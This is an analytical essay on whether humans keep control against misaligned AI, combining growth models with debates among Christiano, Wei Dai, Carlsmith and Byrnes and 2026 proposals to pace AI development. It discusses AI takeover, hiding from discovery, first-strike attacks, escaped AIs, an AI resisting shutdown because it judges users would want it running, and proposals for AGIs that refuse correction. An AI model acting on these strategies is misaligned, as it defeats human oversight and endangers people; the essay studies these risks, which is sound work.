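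The essay also describes an effect that could help people. Trammell and Patel, following the economist Thomas Piketty, report that large fortunes grow faster partly because their owners save more, but mainly because they earn higher returns. Between 1980 and 2010, the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones, which Piketty attributes to better managers and a wider choice of investments. If size still brought higher returns in an automated economy, a human fund of 9.9 units would have an advantage over a misaligned AI with 1. But people would have to pool their money to get this advantage, and AI could well reduce it by making good investment management cheap enough for everyone.

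### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai thought Christiano's talk of a one-time advantage was "too glib". Even a one-time loss worried Dai because people might conclude, after thinking it over, that they should have cared much more about the long run. Their early spending would then have been a mistake by their own standards. Christiano replied that he also worried about people misunderstanding or neglecting the long-run future, particularly that they might hand their resources to a misaligned AI that seemed like a good idea at the time.

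He doubted that the loss would come only once because some people's values are inconsistent over time. The fund in the example works only if nobody raids it. If each generation spent half of what the previous one had set aside, the fund would be smaller than the misaligned AI's holdings by the fourth generation.

Dai's larger objection was about leaving people in charge. Christiano wants AI to be corrigible, meaning that it should help people stay informed, correct its mistakes and keep control. Dai argued that an AI that respects its user's mistakes will do worse than one that works out the user's real goals and plans for them with superhuman skill. He compared this to chess against a superhuman opponent, where a player may see the opponent taking better positions but can respond only by handing every move to an AI that plays to win.

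Christiano answered that the AI would choose the moves, not the user. The instruction would be closer to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want" than to "start a car company". Even an AI that knew nothing about its user could look for resources that are useful for many goals. If the user expected a rival's resources to be more valuable, the AI would serve the user better by gathering the same kind of resources.

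Dai suspected that Christiano was using "what the user wants" to mean both small, immediate wishes, such as fixing a bug or booking an appointment, which make an AI look safe, and broad ones, which make it look competitive. Christiano said he meant what people would want on reflection, and that the narrower designs in his earlier writing were steps in training, not the finished AI. Dai then asked about an AI that might resist its user's attempt to switch it off because it had concluded, rightly or wrongly, that the user would on reflection want it to keep running.

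Christiano replied that an AI with a good understanding of people would be right on average when it decided not to obey, but that people might want to make it obey anyway, as a precaution. He didn't have time to say more, and acknowledged that he might be missing something. The precaution is sensible, because people can't easily tell an AI that is right about their deeper wishes from a misaligned one that claims to be. But it brings back the cost Dai worried about, since an AI that must obey will sometimes follow mistaken instructions.

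Waiting for human decisions also slows the aligned side's growth and, like pauses in training, matters most when it recurs. In an economy growing at 0.8 a year, one decision that stopped the aligned side from growing for a year would cut its odds to about 44 to 1, while approvals that took up one month of every year would bring parity after about 69 years. People could reduce the delay by deciding a few large questions and leaving the rest to their AI systems, but they would have to trust those systems further.

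### Values that seek growth for its own sake

Even a paperclip maximiser has a reason to avoid waste, because it wants to use resources for something. Carlsmith describes a harder competitor, which he calls locust-like, that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose burning a galaxy made it possible to reach the next one 1% faster. People and a paperclip maximiser would both rather keep the galaxy, so they could agree not to burn it. Locust-like agents would have no reason to agree, because they value burning resources for its own sake.

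Over ten billion light-years, a 1% advantage in speed gives a lead of 100 million light-years, much more than the usual distance between neighbouring large galaxies. Locust-like agents would also be willing to build weapons indefinitely, so people might have to join an arms race they couldn't end by negotiation. Carlsmith says how bad this would be depends on the physics of settling space, in which he is not an expert.

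A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought he was too pessimistic. The commenter put the chance that defence beats attack in space at perhaps 80%, in which case people could keep whatever they reached first. On that estimate, ignoring the problem would lose something like 20% of the future's value in expectation. Carlsmith had said in the talk that he often meets people who are confident that defence would win, and he seemed surprised by their confidence. The commenter also warned that vacuum decay, a physical process, might let someone with few resources destroy everything, and that a race to launch space probes could favour whoever spent the least time thinking.

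Carlsmith grants that choosing the worst imaginable competitor is slightly unfair, since a real misaligned AI might want something quite different. But if training pushes AIs towards wanting power for its own sake, as Lifland suggests it may, locust-like values would be less exotic. Carlsmith also expects a gradual pull in that direction. An agent that starts to value growth for its own sake may gain a small advantage over one that values it only as a means, so competition could favour partly locust-like agents long before any extreme ones existed.

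### Carlsmith's remedies

The usual answer is to stop such competitors from appearing or growing. That could mean banning the creation of agents with locust-like values, or limiting space settlement, reproduction, technological progress or military power. Christiano similarly argues, about the whole list of failures, that a majority doesn't have to copy a minority's harmful strategy if it can stop the minority from using it.

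Carlsmith finds these remedies frightening. He compares them to Cronus, who in Greek myth ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. People who set out to restrain competition might end up with a version they didn't intend, such as tyranny, a world that stops learning and experimenting, or something like a guild that protects itself from newcomers and does its own work badly. Some of this control might still be needed to stop people from creating minds that want to cause suffering or from spreading recipes for very destructive weapons.

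Ending competition may not be possible. The people in control would have to foresee new threats, prevent splits among themselves and still leave room for their own values to develop. Competition also happens at many levels, between ideas and organisations as well as between agents, and he doubts that anyone knows what ending all of it would involve. If people succeeded and then met an alien civilisation that had never restrained itself, they would lose. He thinks life is probably rare enough that no other civilisation is within reach.

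How much control is worth accepting depends partly on how bad the alternative would be. Locust-like agents would probably be highly intelligent, because they would still have to build spacecraft and solve new problems. If any intelligent agent that can think about itself is conscious, their world would contain a lot of consciousness. That world might also be varied, as ecosystems are. But Carlsmith can also imagine it full of suffering, and he sees little reason for such agents to be kind to the weak. He tentatively concludes that the best futures would need a good deal of restraint on competition, despite the risks.

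### Why these costs might be small or temporary

Christiano expects people's short-term preferences to be mostly compatible with defence and gathering resources, though he isn't confident of it. A majority could also take back a misaligned AI's one-time advantage by taxing savings. In his example, people would have to tax away about nine tenths of the AI's fund to restore the odds to 99 to 1.

People could also let their spending rise, as long as it rose more slowly than the economy. Suppose they start by spending a tenth of their output and then increase that spending at half the economy's rate, which is nearly 50% a year. The total cost is finite, and the odds settle at about 74 to 1. Living standards would improve faster than they ever have, and the misaligned AI would gain only about a third of a percentage point. Leaving the whole Earth to people would also eventually cost little, because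 Earth receives so little of the Sun's energy.

Christiano argued in *Why might the future be good?* (2013) that natural selection doesn't favour selfishness in agents that can plan. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has the same reason to survive and gain resources as someone who wants to fill it with copies of themselves. He thought selection had favoured selfishness in the past because animals don't plan far ahead and parents can't pass on their values reliably. Agents without these limits would compete on patience, so whoever cared most about the distant future would end up controlling it. He expected human preferences about the distant future to be mostly altruistic.

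The argument was about competition among people. A misaligned AI may care about the distant future more than almost anyone does, in which case selection for patience would favour the AI. In a comment on the 2013 post, Wei Dai also doubted that people could build planners with stable values in time, or that such planners would be efficient enough to survive among other designs. Christiano put the chance that people would manage the transition at between 50% and 90%.

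An aligned AI could postpone much of the work of serving human values. It could compete as hard as any rival to settle other stars, then use all its resources for what people value. A probe sent to settle those stars would already need to carry factory designs and maps of the sky, so instructions for what to build afterwards would add almost nothing to its weight. If they slowed the probe by one part in a billion, it would be ten light-years behind after travelling ten billion light-years. The competition would also eventually end, because the expansion of the universe puts the most distant galaxies permanently out of reach. Against rivals that strip resources and move on like locusts, this approach works only if people can defend what they have claimed.

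Early spending is the hardest to postpone. At a growth rate of 0.8 a year, spending one machine's worth of output at the start reduces people's final share as much as spending about 3,000 machines' worth ten years later. Growing first and enjoying the results afterwards would therefore protect that share very well, but it would be hardest on people who are already old, ill or poor, some of whom would not live to see the results.

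## Whether the early period is decisive or only delays a loss

Growing first and spending later is worthwhile only if an early lead lasts. In the growth model, that depends on how long the misaligned AI's handicaps last, whether the alignment tax fades, and how large the initial lead is.

### Short and long handicaps, lasting and fading taxes

The table shows how the aligned side fares in the four main cases, first with a 99-to-1 lead and then with a 60-to-40 one. In every case, the handicap takes 0.3 a year off the misaligned AI's growth rate. It ends after either 2 years, about as long as Cotra thinks AIs might need people once they outdo every expert at computer-based work, or 20 years, which Lee would still consider early. The tax either takes 0.05 a year off the aligned side's growth rate forever, or starts at 0.05 and fades, lowering the logarithm of the odds by 1 in total.

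| Starting shares | Handicap | Lasting tax: parity after | Lasting tax: aligned share in year 50 | Fading tax: aligned share in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 to 1 | 2 years | 104 years | 93.7% | 98.5% |
| 99 to 1 | 20 years | 212 years | over 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 60 to 40 | 2 years | 20 years | 18.3% | about 50% |
| 60 to 40 | 20 years | 128 years | 98.0% | 99.6% |

If people start with 99% and the tax fades, the length of the handicap hardly matters, because they keep nearly everything. If the tax lasts, a longer handicap gives them another century, but the misaligned AI still catches up. The length of the handicap alone decides the outcome only when the lead is narrow and the tax fades. In that case, a two-year handicap produces an even split, while a 20-year handicap leaves people with almost everything.

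A 60-to-40 start is plausible. Rohin Shah doubted that a world that had failed to solve alignment would start at 99 to 1, and a misaligned AI that revealed itself might already control much of what people had given it to run.

The 20-year cases are less realistic because they need an economy that grows by at least 30% a year for two decades while its machines still depend on human workers. If robots improve as slowly as Lee expects, growth would probably be slow too. At 3% a year, an AI that couldn't grow at all for 20 years would fall only as far behind as one that had a handicap of 0.3 for 2 years. A long handicap in the kind of world most likely to produce it may therefore set an AI back little more than a short one.

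So the handicap does not usually decide the contest by shifting the odds, but it could still decide the contest if people used the time to change something else.

### Finding the misaligned AI

People could follow Christiano's suggestion and stop the misaligned AI instead of copying its strategy. This is easiest early on, while its developer still holds its parameters and it runs on other people's chips. If people find and delete it, the alignment tax no longer matters in the contest with that AI.

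If the discovery rate is a steady 30% a year, the chance of finding the AI within T years is 1 − e^(−0.3T). That gives 45% within two years, 78% within five and more than 99% within twenty. Doubling the rate would raise the five-year chance to 95%.

Nobody knows the real discovery rate. OpenAI found out that its agents had attacked Hugging Face a little over two months after the agents first messaged one another, much sooner than would be typical at 30% a year. But those agents made little effort to hide from people, and a hidden AI would probably get better at hiding as it became more capable. If the discovery rate started at 30% a year and halved every year, the chance of ever finding the AI would be only about 35%.

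People may also have several misaligned AIs to find. If there are five, and people find each independently at a rate of 30% a year, the chance of finding all five within five years is about 28%. It would be much higher if people learned from the first discovery how to find the others, which is plausible for AIs from the same training process. Developers could also keep making new ones. If one new misaligned AI appeared each year, about three would be hidden at any time. Finding misaligned AIs therefore removes the threat only if developers also stop producing them.

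Finding one isn't the same as stopping it, either, since people might keep using a profitable AI that they knew to be misaligned.

### Lowering the tax, sharing it, or ending the race early

With a lasting tax of 0.05 and a five-year handicap, parity comes after 122 years. If people used those five years to cut the tax to 0.01, parity would come after about 590 years. If they removed the tax altogether, the odds would stay at 345 to 1. The research people do during the handicap can therefore matter far more than the handicap.

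However, the tax may peak just as the misaligned AI's handicaps are easing. Cotton-Barratt expects the peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent, and an AI of about that ability might also be able to stop hiding and manage without human workers. A peak tax of 0.4 for five years lowers the log odds by 2, more than the 1.5 that a five-year handicap of 0.3 adds.

An agreement or law that required the same costly checks for every AI system could close the gap in growth rates even if the tax never fell, as long as the misaligned AI couldn't avoid the checks. This could work while the AI ran inside a company that obeyed the law, or while governments could track every large collection of chips, but an escaped AI with its own hardware would avoid the checks.

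If the owners of a tenth of the aligned side's resources broke the agreement and their resources grew 0.05 a year faster than the rest, they would own more than the rest of the aligned side after about 44 years. They would be relying on AI systems that nobody had checked, so some of their resources might really belong to the misaligned side.

Lock-in could also make an early lead permanent. An automated economy growing at 0.8 a year would need about 37 years to grow ten-trillionfold and capture most of the Sun's energy. If shares froze at that point, with the 2-year handicap and the lasting tax, people would keep a 96.5% share from a 99-to-1 start but only about 30% from a 60-to-40 start. Faster growth helps whoever is ahead but losing ground, because it leaves less time before shares freeze. This weakens the case for slowing AI down, unless the slowdown also lowers the tax or exposes misaligned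 systems.

### Why defence might fail

In the growth model, influence is proportional to resources, so the side with 99% is safe as long as it stays near 99%. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks that such a large advantage might not be enough. His *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022) gives several reasons why powerful, well-behaved AIs would often fail to protect people from bad ones.

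Attack may be easier than defence, because an attacker needs only one weakness while a defender has to protect every city, water supply and computer network. If it cost $200 to defend against each $1 of attack, a side with 99 times its attacker's resources would still lose.

People may also not trust aligned AIs with defence. An AI that defends a country's networks needs deep access to them, and officials who can't tell whether it is aligned have good reason to refuse. A misaligned AI doesn't need their permission to attack. If people let AI systems use only 1% of the aligned side's resources for defence, the defenders would have about as much as an attacker that held 1% of the total and used all of it.

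Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. He considers three drastic options more likely to work. People could forcibly prevent anyone from building AGI, rely on friendly AGIs that don't accept correction, or build an enormous defence system after a disaster persuades them they need one. He thinks people are unlikely to do any of these, partly because responsible people would be reluctant to use AI so aggressively, and partly because an imperfect attempt could itself be disastrous. The second option also raises the issue of AIs that resist being switched off, which Wei Dai and Christiano disputed.

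Byrnes's argument is mostly about AI that attacks soon, before people have strengthened their defences. If he is right, the early period is when people are most exposed, and a handicap that only slows the AI's growth doesn't protect them.

### How small a share could win

The problem is worse if striking first can decide the outcome. A commenter on Christiano's post compared strategy-stealing to a duel in which the slower gunman plans to copy the faster one. The best strategy is to shoot first, so the slower gunman is shot before he can copy it. The commenter guessed that a group with even 0.25% of the world's resources would have a high chance of victory with current technology, because attack is so much easier than defence.

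Others replied that the assumption requires only that an equally good strategy exist, not that the majority copy each move it sees an opponent make. The majority could in principle strike first. Some items on Christiano's list also cover threats and destruction. But although a hidden AI knows where the people are, they can't strike first at it because they don't know it exists.

The 0.25% figure is a guess, but it shows how much the choice of test matters. In the growth model, with a 99-to-1 lead over the misaligned AI, its share of all resources never falls below 0.6% under a two-year handicap or 0.29% under a five-year one, so in both cases it could strike at any time. After a 20-year handicap it would hold less than 0.01%, and under the lasting tax it would take until about year 92 to get back to 0.25%. Parity would then still be more than a century away. If a small share is enough to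 win, the years to parity greatly overstate how long people are safe.

An online essay, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, applies similar reasoning to AIs that obey their owners. If several groups control AIs that can improve themselves, any of them could tell its AI to hide, build self-copying factories, make itself smarter and attack once it had a weapon that would work. Whoever does this first probably wins, so each group has a reason to act before the others do. The essay compares this to a prisoner's dilemma with a growing number of players, in which each gains by betraying the others although all would be better off if nobody did.

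The risk of an attack depends heavily on how many groups could launch one. The essay notes that the world has survived nuclear weapons so far, but only nine countries have them. If each of nine groups had a 1% chance of attacking each year, the chance of an attack within ten years would be about 60%. With a hundred groups, it would be 63% within a single year.

A reader objected that if the first attack wins, a responsible group could also act first and stop anyone else from building such AIs. The essay's defence was that responsible people would hesitate to risk mass destruction, so the worst actor would probably move first. This defence depends on people's character rather than on the technology, and a government that believed it was in this situation might not hesitate for long. The essay's conclusion changed somewhat after the discussion, and is now that the first groups to control such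 AIs will probably try to stop the others, even at some risk.

Whether the first attack wins depends on which weapons exist. The essay quotes the writer Eli Tyre, who argues that a pre-emptive move becomes necessary if conflict comes to depend on a technology that is cheap or quiet to develop and that favours either the attacker or the more intelligent side. Tyre thinks this is likely because attackers choose the method, and even if defence beats attack for most weapons, they will look for the exception.

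These arguments assume that the attacker can survive the consequences of its attack. An AI that still needs human workers could not sustain itself after killing everyone, but it could disable governments and leave the workforce alive.

### An AI that can't afford to wait

An AI that expects its developer to replace it soon may attack despite a poor chance of success, and such attacks could either save people or ruin them.

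Suppose each of ten successive models tries to take over, with a 5% chance of success. If people learn nothing from the failures, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 40%. If each failure has a 50% chance of prompting a permanent fix, that chance is about 10%. The value of early, clumsy attempts therefore depends on whether people respond to them. OpenAI was slow to respond to the warnings before the Hugging Face attack.

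If new models came out more slowly, a hidden AI that expected to stay in use for two years rather than six months would have less reason to gamble. People would have more time to look for it, but they might see fewer failed attempts and so have fewer clues.

### Proposals to buy time

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signers included senior executives. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* gives the full text and rough estimates, based on employee numbers from LinkedIn, of the share who had signed at each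 company. On the day of publication, these were about 10% of employees at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI, and 2% at Google and its AI company DeepMind.

The statement says that each company and country faces strong pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together don't exist. It doesn't yet ask anyone to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likewise said that no company could risk slowing down alone.

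In September, Dario Amodei (2026) went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was the Hugging Face incident, which had shown him what a group of agents might do with greater abilities and the same degree of misalignment. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, such a group could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

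His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access that employees have, so the evaluators could check safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with government help where the law prevented this. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. In the growth model, the evaluators would mainly raise the rate of discovery, and the agreements would spread the alignment tax.

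Amodei believed that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to advance alignment. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the problems researchers needed to study, but he wrote that today's models provide almost endless material for this work. Mowshowitz quotes someone who had changed his mind for a similar reason. He thought a year's pause at the time of GPT-2, an early language model, would have changed nothing, but that AI agents had since made the best alignment researchers so much faster that six months might decide the outcome.

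In the model, if the tax faded and the slowdown lengthened a 2-year handicap by one year, the aligned side's final share would rise from 98.5% to 98.9% with a 99-to-1 start, and from 50% to 58% with a 60-to-40 start. Two extra years would raise it to 99.2% and 65%, respectively. If the tax lasted, each extra year would delay parity by only six years. The gain is much greater if the time is used to lower the tax, as Amodei intends.

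However, a slowdown might lengthen the handicap by less than it delays new models. His proposal limits how fast companies improve models, but not how fast they build robots, chip factories and power stations. If companies kept building these, a misaligned AI that later became capable enough to run them would have more of them available. And a slowdown that delayed everything equally, including safety research and the search for hidden AIs, would change only the dates, so it helps to the extent that some useful work continues at full speed.

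### Objections to slowing down

Some critics objected to the people making the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse but didn't think the industry should police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described reactions ranging from calling the essay marketing to saying only a complete stop would be enough.

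Smaller companies feared that a freeze would protect the leaders. WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) quotes David Bellamy, a researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models in the United Arab Emirates. He estimated that the institute's model was about six months behind the best and thought a freeze would let whoever had the strongest model dominate the market. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, said much the same about a slowdown that companies arranged privately. Four customers of AI companies sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow progress.

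These are serious objections about competition among companies, but they bear less directly on the contest with misaligned AI, which depends on the aligned side's total. A freeze that kept the leaders in front would leave fewer companies able to make a dangerous mistake, but a flaw in one company's training process could then affect more of the economy.

The most important objection to a slowdown by one country is competition from China. If American companies slowed down while Chinese ones did not, the developers most concerned about safety could lose their lead. President Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown, and TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that Beijing dismissed it as a Cold War tactic.

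In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argued that limits on American AI development would slow China as well. Chinese companies learn partly by training their own models on the outputs of American ones, and slower American progress would leave them with weaker models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. The proposals came from about a week's work, and the writers called them tentative.

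ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the US, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow so closely. If American companies waited six months longer to release each model, Chinese companies would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on American computing power would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it, because each step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. If each step took ten times as much, a company that gave up half of its computing power would lose only about three tenths of a step.

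The slipstream argument would also apply to some misaligned AIs. An escaped AI that kept itself up to date by stealing the newest models would slow down when the leading companies did, unless it could do its own research.

Others thought the proposals too weak. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, commented on the July statement clause by clause, and Mowshowitz reproduces his comments. Soares welcomed the admission that society might need to buy time, but he saw little use in "security measures" once machines were rapidly improving themselves. He thought people needed time in order to avoid building such machines at all, and that a year or two of better safety work would only postpone the loss. Mowshowitz found some of this too harsh, and valued the statement because so many people could sign it.

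### From September to December 2026

The first step of Amodei's plan progressed fastest. OpenAI matched the commitment to outside evaluators, and according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, six METR researchers had been working inside Anthropic since mid-October. But in December, Mowshowitz complained in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies were not giving evaluators the full access they had promised, because they also wanted to protect their trade secrets. Evaluators without full access will find a hidden AI less often.

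Anthropic and OpenAI also kept launching frontier models after September, according to a Bulgarian news report, *Страх от загуба на контрол*, which notes that both companies say they meant to slow down, not stop. Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out in November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

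On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from building its successors without people, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He still considered a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable because he thought that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI were great, and that people could build it safely.

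The speed limit is a waiting period before a new model may help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that Anthropic set itself a 14-day wait and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic's rule exempts safety work. A new model can therefore help with safety research before capabilities research, which might give safety work a small head start in each generation.

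If a company finished a new frontier model every six months, a 14-day wait would cover about 8% of the time, and 60 to 90 days would cover a third to a half. The effect on growth would be smaller, because older models could continue the research. In the worst case, research would stop during a 90-day wait, and the company's progress would slow by a third. If the whole aligned side slowed by that much in an economy that otherwise doubled every year, a misaligned AI that ignored the law would go from a 99-to-1 disadvantage to parity in about 20 years. A misaligned AI inside the company would have to wait like any other model, unless it could do the research secretly.

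Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that the plan relies on the regulator, which has not been aligned either. Mowshowitz's complaint was closer to Soares's. He wanted Amodei to say plainly whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined it, and to explain why he believed his company could build AI safely. He also expected that a company could meet a requirement for risk assessments without taking it seriously.

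Congress may now be more willing to act. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democrats will take control of both chambers in January 2027 and that their leaders have joined calls for legislation. Trump could still veto a bill. A law that passed in 2027 and took a year to come into force would do so after the 6 to 12 months in which Amodei feared a group of agents might become able to take over the internet.

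### What a delay costs

Christiano's argument about astronomical time makes the loss from a delay look very small. If the resources within reach shrink over about ten billion years, a two-year delay gives up roughly one part in five billion of them. Someone who cared only about the distant future should accept that loss for even a tiny improvement in the chance that people keep control.

People alive now lose more from the delay. In the essay where he calls for more time, Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

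The astronomical argument also assumes that everyone waits. In an economy growing at 0.8 a year, a misaligned AI that kept growing for two years while the aligned side stood still would cut the aligned side's odds from 99:1 to about 20:1. From a 60:40 start, the aligned share would fall to 23%. At 3% growth, the same two years would lower 99:1 odds only to about 93:1. The loss from a pause is therefore far smaller before automation takes off than after, and smaller still if the pause also binds the misaligned AI.
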